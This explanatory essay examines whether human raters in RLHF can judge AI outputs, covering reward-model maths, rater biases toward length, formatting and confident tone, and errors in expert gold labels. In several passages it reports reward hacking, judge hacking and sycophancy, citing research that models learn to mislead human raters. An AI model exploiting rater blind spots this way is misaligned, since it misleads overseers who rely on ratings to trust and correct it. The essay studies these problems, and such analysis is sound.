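# Can human raters still judge AI outputs on the features that training rewards?

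## How human ratings become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models using people's judgements of the models' outputs. Human raters score or compare outputs, and a reward model, usually itself a language model, learns to predict their judgements. The model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers adopted RLHF because usefulness, honesty and clear explanation are hard to put into a formula, but people can often recognise them.

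The method depends on raters recognising good outputs. The computer scientist Chip Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, points out that most people can tell when a first grader's maths is wrong, but few can do the same for a PhD-level solution. When raters can't tell, the reward model still learns to predict their choices, and the policy still learns to produce the outputs they favour.

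### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks for a short Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The policy writes two answers. Answer A is a few bare lines of working code. Answer B has headings, comments and a worked example on five numbers, but its code fails on lists of even length because it returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. A rater sees both answers and picks the one they think is better. Developers collect many such choices over many prompts. Some also let raters declare a tie, which *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, records as 0.5, halfway between a vote for one answer and a vote for the other.

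By this point, developers have normally fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), this fine-tuned model often serves as the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. Developers may collect all the comparisons in advance or gather more as the policy changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these approaches offline and online RLHF, and notes that good preference data are expensive and slow to collect in either case.

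A choice is not a number, and training needs a number. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each output gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

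If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The formula can also be inverted to calculate the score difference from raters' preferences. If a share p of raters prefer A, then A's score minus B's is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Share of raters who prefer A | Score difference, r_A − r_B |
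|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

In practice, the reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a score. Developers adjust its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes this as maximising the average of log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all comparisons. If many raters see the same pair and the network is flexible enough, the best fit predicts that an output will be chosen with a probability equal to the share of raters who chose it.

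The scores have no zero point, since adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, not that it is correct. When both answers in a comparison are wrong, the rater still has to pick one (unless ties are allowed), and the reward model learns to give that answer a higher score.

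In the last stage, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the policy close to the starting model, developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is a constant τ (tau) times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy that would maximize the average score minus this penalty gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When τ is small, even modest differences in score change the policy a lot.

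Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced this two-step procedure in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots, with people comparing short stretches of behaviour. Long Ouyang and colleagues applied it to instruction-following language models in 2022. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents preference data, a Bradley-Terry reward model and KL-regularised training as the core of RLHF, alongside newer variants. The best known variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has no separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives DPO by rewriting the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities and substituting that into the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy then trains directly on the same human comparisons, including the raters' mistakes.

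### What developers want, what raters choose and what the reward model predicts

Developers want the output to have some property, such as correctness. The gold label is the best available answer to whether it does, obtained independently of the rating in question. The rater's verdict can differ from the gold label, and the reward model's prediction of that verdict can differ from both. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish all three in experiments on programming problems and questions about long passages of text.

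| | Questions about a passage | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | The answer that three to five people settled on without a time limit | Whether the program passes every unit test, 34 on average |
| Rater's verdict | One person's decision within 3 minutes, with the passage at hand | One person's decision within 10 minutes, with the option of running the program |
| Training reward | The score of a reward model fitted to human judgements | Whether the program passes the two simplest unit tests |

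Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward to resemble their raters. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, with no large or awkward inputs. The reward, which used only two easy tests, correlated with human verdicts at 0.59. That was almost as high as the correlation between one human's verdicts and another's (0.63), and higher than the correlation between the full test suite and human verdicts (0.49).

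If the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgments, more comparisons or a better network can help, and a person who looks at the resulting outputs will often notice that something is wrong. But when the raters' own judgments differ from the gold label, more of the same ratings only train the reward model to reproduce their errors more exactly. Wen and colleagues consider this second case more harmful, because people can reject an output they recognise as bad but will not reject one they have been convinced is good. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the errors of a human or AI judge.

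Gold labels also have limits. A program that passes 34 tests can still fail a 35th, and experts in some professional fields dispute the reference answers.

Measuring how far raters depart from the gold label takes two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that a rater accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that a rater accepts. Suppose a rater checks 100 programs, of which 60 work and 40 do not, and accepts 54 of the working programs and 12 of the broken ones. The true positive rate is 54/60, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 12/40, or 30%. A single accuracy figure, 82% here, doesn't show that the rater errs more often on broken programs. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when most outputs are correct. If 95 of 100 programs work, a rater who accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

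Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct and counted confidence above 50% as acceptance. Before any RLHF, raters judging answers to questions about passages accepted 41% of the wrong answers in one sample and 47% in another.

### A polished wrong answer

In the median function example, answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is wrong but polished. Suppose 30% of raters notice that B fails on lists of even length and choose A. The other 70% think both functions work and choose B because it is better presented. The false positive rate on B across all raters is therefore 70%.

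Raters prefer B, the broken function, in 700 of 1,000 comparisons. The reward model fits that share, so it scores B higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The model predicts the raters' preferences perfectly, and no rater was unusually careless or dishonest.

Collecting more ratings makes this worse in one respect, because the estimated difference converges on 0.85 with the wrong sign. Its standard error is about 0.22 with 100 comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000.

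The score's effect on the policy depends on the KL penalty. Suppose that before training the policy wrote A nine times for every B, and consider only these two answers. With τ at 1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of B by 7/3, and B's share rises from 10% to about 21%. With τ at 0.1, it multiplies the odds by (7/3) to the tenth power, nearly 4,800, and B's share rises to 99.8%. In that case, a policy that usually wrote a working function now almost always writes the broken one, even though the raters chose honestly.

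The result depends on the 30%, which is an assumption. If everyone who misses the error prefers the polished answer, more than half of the raters must catch the error for the right answer to get the higher reward. The baseline raters in Wen and colleagues' study caught between 53% and 59% of wrong answers. They judged one output at a time, so the comparison is loose, but with those rates the right answer in the example leads by a reward of only about 0.1 to 0.4.

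The preference for polish matters as much as the missed errors. Suppose both answers were equally plain, so that the 70% who miss the error choose at random. B then wins 35% of the comparisons, and the right answer's reward is higher by about 0.62, even though raters miss the error just as often. Random mistakes weaken the signal, but enough comparisons can recover it, whereas mistakes that all go in the same direction can reverse it. A real reward model is one network fitted to thousands of different prompts, usually with few votes on any one pair, so it has to score new answers by features they share with old ones. Presentation is easier for it to learn than correct behaviour on lists of even length.

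### Where human judgement enters training in 2026

Developers still use comparisons to train leading models, but they disclose little about how much they rely on them. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms to improve its models by "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It does not say there how many comparisons it uses or how much weight they have relative to other rewards. When version 5.2 followed in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the card's summary of training, as he wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Google DeepMind lists human-preference data among the post-training data in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

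Experts also contribute by writing rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer must meet. A scorer, usually a language model, then scores each output against the list. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains without verifiable rewards, which are rewards computed by a check such as running a unit test or comparing the output with a known answer. For the median function, a rubric might include "handles lists of even length". The scorer then doesn't have to think of that problem unaided, but the expert writing the rubric still does.

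Models now also write many rubrics, so humans contribute less directly to the reward. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an experiment that trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the same recipe on machine-generated rubrics from two different generators. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did the scoring during training. Expert judgement came in after training, when Gemini used expert rubrics to grade the trained models on new tasks. Much of this work assumes that rubrics generated from reference answers are roughly as informative as those that experts write, but *JudgmentBench* treats that as an open question for professional fields.

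OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that experienced professionals created data representing real knowledge work, and that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on their settings. The summary does not separate ratings from ordinary conversation in these interactions. Chatbot Arena is a clearer case of user feedback because visitors type their own prompts, see answers from two models and vote for one. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on such votes.

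Some of the supervision no longer involves a person. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. People still help decide which AI judges, the language models that stand in for raters, to trust. These judges are commonly tested on how often they agree with humans, and Huyen cites a 2023 result in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. Human choices can also shape the judge directly. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), an AI judge scores two answers separately against a rubric, and training rewards it when its scores rank the answers in the same order as the human preference data. On the median function, a judge that matched human preferences perfectly would score the broken version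 higher seven times out of ten.

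## What raters respond to and how often they agree

The median function example assumed that raters who miss an error choose the better-presented answer. Raters can see headings and comments at a glance, but to find the error they have to run the code on a list of even length or work through it by hand. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) expected raters to behave this way in general, because they look for shortcuts and fluency is easier to judge than facts. Researchers can now check that expectation against real choices in public leaderboards and published preference datasets.

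### Length and formatting

Researchers usually look for the influence of presentation by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

On a leaderboard, r_A and r_B are the scores of the models that wrote the two answers. Each d is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as length, measured in standard deviations. Each γ (gamma) is that feature's weight, estimated from the votes. If γ for length is positive, the longer of two answers from equally rated models tends to win.

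LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, fitted this formula using answer length and counts of headers, bold passages and list items. Arena reports that length was the dominant factor and formatting had secondary effects. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that makes a similar adjustment and also accounts for how long each answer took to load.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer with one standard deviation more of each kind of formatting. The first column gives the results when each feature is analysed alone, the second when all five are analysed together, and the third when length, vocabulary and sentence structure are added.

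| Formatting | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

These are changes in odds, so +27% raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%, and +11% raises it to 53%. Most of the figures shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more bold text and lists, so the figure for one feature considered alone also reflects the effects of the others.

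The strongest positive association in the full analysis was with varied vocabulary, at 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to total length. Unlike bold text, varied vocabulary can only be noticed by reading, so many voters probably did read the responses. In conversations with several turns, bold text mattered much less, while vocabulary mattered about as much as before. People who spend longer with a model may pay less attention to its formatting, but users decide whether to continue, so those who did may have differed from the start from those who didn't.

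In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors compared assistants that ten AI agents had trained from the same base model, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. This figure probably overstates the preference for length, since better assistants may also write more. When Huang and colleagues estimated the effects of style together with each assistant's rating, length had a weight of 0.17 in the first round of voting, with a 95% interval that included zero, and 0.39 in the second. A weight of 0.39 gives the longer answer about a 60% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Bold text had a clear effect in the first round and none in the second. With around a thousand votes per round, this is good evidence that people favour long, formatted answers, but weak evidence about which of those features attracts them.

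Adjusting for style can change a ranking considerably. In *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own assistant led the best agent-trained one by 21 points before adjustment and by one point after. On Compar:IA, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. Arena has shown its style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues.

An adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, though. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings can make it easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted and unadjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no sign that the adjusted one measured capability better. The adjustment estimates which model people would prefer if the answers looked alike, so it doesn't correct for any errors that voters missed.

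Tastes in formatting also differ between people. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data down into a few recognisable patterns, on the differences between paired answers. A language model described each pattern, and the researchers estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of winning with word count held constant. In data from Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised that chance by 19 percentage points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points, yet an estimated 18% of raters there preferred paragraphs. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices would give lower scores to the answers those raters liked.

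### Confidence, tone and agreement with the rater

Raters can notice a confident tone nearly as easily as bold text, but they need knowledge or checking to tell whether the confidence is justified. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Assertiveness and quality ratings correlated at 0.68.

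That alone could mean that better answers deserve a more confident tone. To find out, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and treated their own labels as approximately correct. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The models date from 2023 and the researchers knew what they were testing, but the experiment has the advantage over the leaderboard studies of changing the tone deliberately.

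Newer data show the same pattern in some settings. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points. The HH-RLHF finding groups honest doubt with evasion, and raters may be right to reject evasion. But Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model could learn that all uncertainty is bad.

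Raters also tend to prefer answers with a positive tone. Arena had a language model classify the tone of chatbot answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost to very negative answers 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Arena didn't vary tone while keeping the rest of the answer the same, so the positive answers may also have been better in other ways.

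Raters notice at once when an answer agrees with their opinions, but this is harder for researchers to detect because the text of two answers doesn't show what the rater believes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* offers some indirect evidence. In PRISM, a dataset whose participants were free to raise subjects such as abortion and religion, a neutral tone gained 9 points, definitive opinions lost 8, and declining to express any view lost 14. Community Alignment raters favoured optimistic answers that left out criticism, by 12 points, while Reddit users favoured a critical stance. Raters across these datasets therefore didn't consistently favour either flattery or candour. However, Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that training on preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

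Raters sometimes recognise a property but want the opposite of what the developer wants. The largest effect that Movva and colleagues report on Chatbot Arena data is a 31-point penalty for refusing a request. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and voters chose the other, less safe answer. HH-RLHF raters tended to do the opposite, marking answers down for complying with violent or illegal requests. Movva and colleagues found that reversing 1,000 of the Arena labels before training a reward model raised its accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% on a test of safety judgements where guessing would score 25%.

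### Factual accuracy and correctness

Surge AI gives an example from the same leaderboard, though it sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in criticising free votes. A voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, which most people could work out with a calculator if they thought to check. One vote can't show how common such mistakes are.

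Hosking and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of error lower an answer's overall quality score. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request, while another scored the same answers for quality from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors and statements that misrepresented information in the request lowered it much less. The first group did mark such errors, so at least some people could find them. The second group, which applied its own criteria, either missed them or didn't mind them much.

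Movva and colleagues found large effects of formatting and tone in data that excluded maths, coding and other questions with an objectively right answer. They removed these questions partly because correctness might dominate people's choices on them, so their results don't show that raters ignore correctness. Presentation also explains only part of raters' choices. The analysis of French votes predicted only 64% of them correctly, even with every measured feature and the identity of both models. The rest of the variation presumably depends on content, personal taste and chance, in proportions that nobody has measured.

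On *RSI Arena*, human ratings and progress on benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73 across the models. But the assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for high-school students, ranked eighth of ten among human voters. Skill at competition mathematics therefore didn't decide the votes, though this doesn't show that people voted for wrong answers, since visitors could ask whatever they liked.

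### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers rarely have gold labels for the outputs they send to raters. They can easily measure how often raters agree, and they often treat high agreement as a sign of good data.

Suppose two raters judge a pair of answers independently, and each has a 70% chance of choosing the right one. Both choose correctly 49% of the time and both choose wrongly 9% of the time, so they agree in 58% of cases. If each instead has a 70% chance of choosing the *wrong* answer, as in the median function example, they still agree in 58% of cases. A developer therefore can't tell from the agreement rate whether the raters are usually right or usually wrong.

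Keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree strengthens the majority view, so it can make the labels less accurate when most raters are wrong. If 70% of labels are correct, this filter raises that share to 84%, because 49 of every 58 agreements are right. If 70% are wrong, the share of wrong labels rises to 84% instead.

Real raters show the same gap. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters always agree. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, both of which the researchers call good. Yet when the researchers later checked answers themselves, they found that crowdworkers had undercounted factual errors.

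The raters were also paying attention. Hosking and colleagues planted answers to a different prompt, and raters scored them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. But raters also marked these answers down for factual errors, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true and raters had been told to judge facts independently of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error. If so, raters who share a first impression would agree about errors that aren't there.

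### When experts and crowdworkers rate the same answers

If raters can agree on the wrong answer, it matters who the raters are. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined two datasets in which two groups of raters had rated the same pairs of answers. The larger, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison.

The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. They could choose A, B or tie, so not all of these disagreements were opposite verdicts, but in each case there was no shared expert view to compare with the crowdworkers'. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed among themselves. The second dataset, MT-Bench, allowed a similar test with the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts.

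| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Crowdworkers and experts | Benchmark authors and experts |
| Comparisons with both groups unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups gave different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank, out of six | 0 | 0 |

On MultiPref, both crowdworkers chose one answer and both experts chose the other in about 265 comparisons. Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, because people are more likely to be unanimous on easy comparisons. The share depends heavily on how split votes are counted. If every split counts as a tie, the same 265 cases make up 2.5% of all 10,461 comparisons. Under the rule Jha used for the ranking, which resolves splits in favour of A, then B, then a tie, the groups named opposite winners on 29.8%. The differences were not confined to closely matched models. Under one measure, the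 groups' labels differed on 48% of comparisons between the most similar models and 51% between the least similar.

Some of the 9.2% may be due to chance. If experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable, and each person independently picked the more popular answer 82% of the time, two pairs would still reach opposite verdicts in about 9% of the cases where the members of each pair agreed. Randomly regrouping the four raters on each comparison into two pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from a real difference between the groups, but Jha reports no such test.

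The six models ranked in the same order whether Jha used labels from experts or crowdworkers. A ranking averages over thousands of comparisons per model, so a reversal in one model's favour can cancel a reversal against it. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and most adjacent models were far enough apart to keep their order. One adjacent pair was only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would swap places. At least one model changed places in 28% of random resamples of the comparisons. Four of the five ways of handling split votes also left the order unchanged. The fifth moved four of the six models, which Jha attributes to a skew in the data towards answer B.

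When more models share the same range of win rates, their ranking is more likely to change between groups. Jha estimated this effect by holding the measured shift between groups constant. Ten models would be 2.2 points apart, giving each of the nine neighbouring pairs roughly a 20% chance of swapping. The probability that at least one model moves would be 0.86 with ten models and 0.9997 with twenty.

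These probabilities are rough. The formula behind them matches the 28% from resampling only if we assume the six models are evenly spaced. With the actual gaps between the models, it gives about 60%, so it may overstate how easily models change places. But real leaderboards often have many nearly tied models, which makes swaps more likely. Either way, as Jha argues, a stable order among six models is weak evidence that a leaderboard of fifty would be stable.

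Agreement between crowdworkers' and experts' rankings of models is even weaker evidence about a reward model. Suppose models X and Y each answer two prompts. Crowdworkers prefer X's answer on the first and Y's on the second, while experts prefer the reverse. X and Y tie under either set of labels, so the rankings agree. But a reward model has to score individual answers and learns from each comparison separately, so reversing a label reverses which answer it learns to score higher. A reward model fitted to the crowd's labels would learn the opposite of the experts' preference on both prompts, and the rankings would not show this.

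Jha infers this from how reward models learn and did not train one. Random reversals would partly offset each other, but consistent ones, as with the polished function, would not. If crowdworkers regularly choose the more confident answer where experts choose the more accurate one, the model will learn to reward confidence. Single labels also matter for checking AI judges, and the three judges Jha tested agreed slightly more with the crowd than with the experts.

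### How people produce ratings

Paid raters follow instructions that ask for more than accuracy. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents from an OpenAI project with hundreds of contractors. A contractor reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several replies. The contractor has to guess the user's intent, sometimes with the help of a summary of the user's earlier conversations. One guide asks for replies that understand the user's intent, are helpful and accurate, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so a contractor who gives credit for tone is following the instructions. The documents also show OpenAI training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

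Raters can check only as much as their time allows. Wen and colleagues gave raters at most 10 minutes. Visitors to a public arena can take as long as they like, but many decide quickly. Huang and colleagues removed votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, along with other noisy votes, which left 1,291 of the 1,685 votes in the first round. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. This shows that they were reading, but an off-topic answer is far easier to spot than a false one.

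Pay varies a great deal. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles four freelance journalists who did this kind of work. Bisma Farooq, in India, did annotation for Invisible Technologies. She had to compete for assignments and earned more by completing more tasks. Khaleda Khan, in Canada, spent six months at xAI checking sources and correcting made-up facts, and earned more than she had in journalism. Payment by the task gives people a reason to hurry, because they lose money when they stop to look up a doubtful claim. We can't tell from four interviews how common each arrangement is or how many errors it causes.

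Some raters save time by having a chatbot do their work. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors on OpenAI projects describe colleagues being fired for it. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time". Another admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which hires many of these contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The projects can involve more than ten thousand people, but neither the contractors nor Mercor said how many use AI, and the number of dismissals would leave out anyone who wasn't caught.

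Raters who use AI to do their work are difficult to catch. OpenAI's documents tell reviewers to look at the overall pattern of a rater's work and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. The signs they look for include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. The first two appear only in written comments. When a rater just picks A or B, speed is almost the only clue, and someone using AI can hide it by waiting before submitting.

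Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and who either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. A few people like this do limited harm. If 70% of honest raters prefer one answer and a tenth of all raters choose at random, its share falls to 68%. If that tenth picks whichever answer seems worse, it falls to 66%. (In the median function example, a saboteur who missed the error would actually choose the working function.)

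Raters who use chatbots could do more damage, because their mistakes may not be independent. If three raters paste the same two answers into the same model, they'll probably submit the same verdict. Their agreement will look like good data, but it reflects only one judgement, and if the model is wrong, all three labels are wrong. A person submitted each of these "human" labels, but may not have made the judgement. Developers who use such labels to check whether an AI judge agrees with people may partly be checking whether it agrees with another AI.

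## How well experts judge work at the limit of their competence

Developers can avoid some of these problems by hiring specialists and paying them enough to do the work properly. Specialists know things that most crowdworkers don't, but their labels can still be unreliable. Even on everyday prompts, the two screened experts who rated each MultiPref comparison disagreed half the time.

An expert may not know enough to see an error, may not have time to look for it, or may face a question on which competent people disagree. Developers can address the first two problems by hiring someone better informed or paying for more hours, but neither will settle a real disagreement between experts.

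### Errors in the experts' own answers

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished problems from current research, with solutions. They collected 50 problems, on subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert on the subject could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer.

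The organisers treated the specialists' solutions as the correct answers. To simplify grading, they changed questions that asked for formulas so that the answers were numbers. One question originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The organisers specified the particle's mass and speed and the material's properties, so the answer became two numbers that an AI agent was unlikely to guess. Grading then meant comparing the agent's numbers with the expert's.

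GPT-6 Astra's numerical answers differed from the experts' on several problems, and the organisers at first marked Astra wrong. They then rechecked the problems with the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers proved right in all of these cases. Its final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

These experts chose the problems themselves, and many adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they could reuse their code. If they made mistakes despite these advantages, a hired rater seeing a problem for the first time will probably make more. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so a single rater probably could not judge the whole set.

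Mistakes in gold labels matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the expert answers used as labels are wrong, and a model never makes the same mistake as the expert. A model that gets 40% of the problems wrong will disagree with the experts on 42.4% of them, and the model will be right in only about 6% of those disagreements. A model that gets 2% wrong will be right in about 66% of its disagreements. If developers used these answers as a training reward, most of the penalties for the stronger model would fall on correct work.

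The physicists found their errors because the model's answers differed from theirs. If the model had made the same mistakes, nobody would have had a reason to check again. Some of the experts had used AI tools while solving their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions that didn't specify a convention, so more than one number could be correct, and the organisers widened the answer key.

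### Six minutes per proposal

The physicists could spend a day on a problem because they only had to solve it once, but raters usually have much less time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They first had to measure how well researchers predict each other's preferences.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. Raters had 90 minutes for every five questions, or six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for an hour per five questions and revised their scores.

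Nobody carried out the projects, so researchers' preferences could only be checked against the opinions of other researchers. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Chance agreement would be 50%.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
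|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't make the researchers agree more with outsiders overall. Agreement rose only on comparisons where they were strongly confident, which after discussion were 65 of the 353. On the rest, their judgements would have given a developer almost no information about what another researcher would prefer.

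Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs. They then compared the gold labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first one, and the preferences matched 77% of the time.

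This 77%, which the benchmark reports as the accuracy of human experts, is the rate of agreement on pairs that one expert had already found easy to separate. If every pair has a right answer and two researchers make independent errors equally often, 77% agreement would mean that each is right about 87% of the time, and the 53% agreement in the unfiltered data would mean about 62%. As with crowdworkers, the same agreement rates would arise if each researcher were wrong about 87% or 62% of the time.

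AI judges did worse. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the gold labels 60% of the time, narrowly above chance for 92 pairs, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some models changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

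A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the study gave the humans too few resources to form a considered opinion. The recorded discussions partly support this, so more time might have helped. Language models sorted the disagreements by cause, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

| Cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
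| Different views on importance, feasibility and novelty, or on how to weigh them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

Misreadings and missing background account for about a quarter of the disagreements. Slower reading would prevent many of the misreadings, and a literature search would fill in the background. The two largest causes, which together account for 44%, would probably remain even if raters had longer sessions. Running the experiments could eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but raters have to give a verdict before then.

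Expert time is also expensive when tasks are long. METR, a nonprofit, measures AI capabilities partly by how long people need for the same tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if METR had two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, the work would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A rater who can check an output only by redoing the task needs just as long, and 50 outputs are very few for training a reward model.

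### Questions on which experts differ

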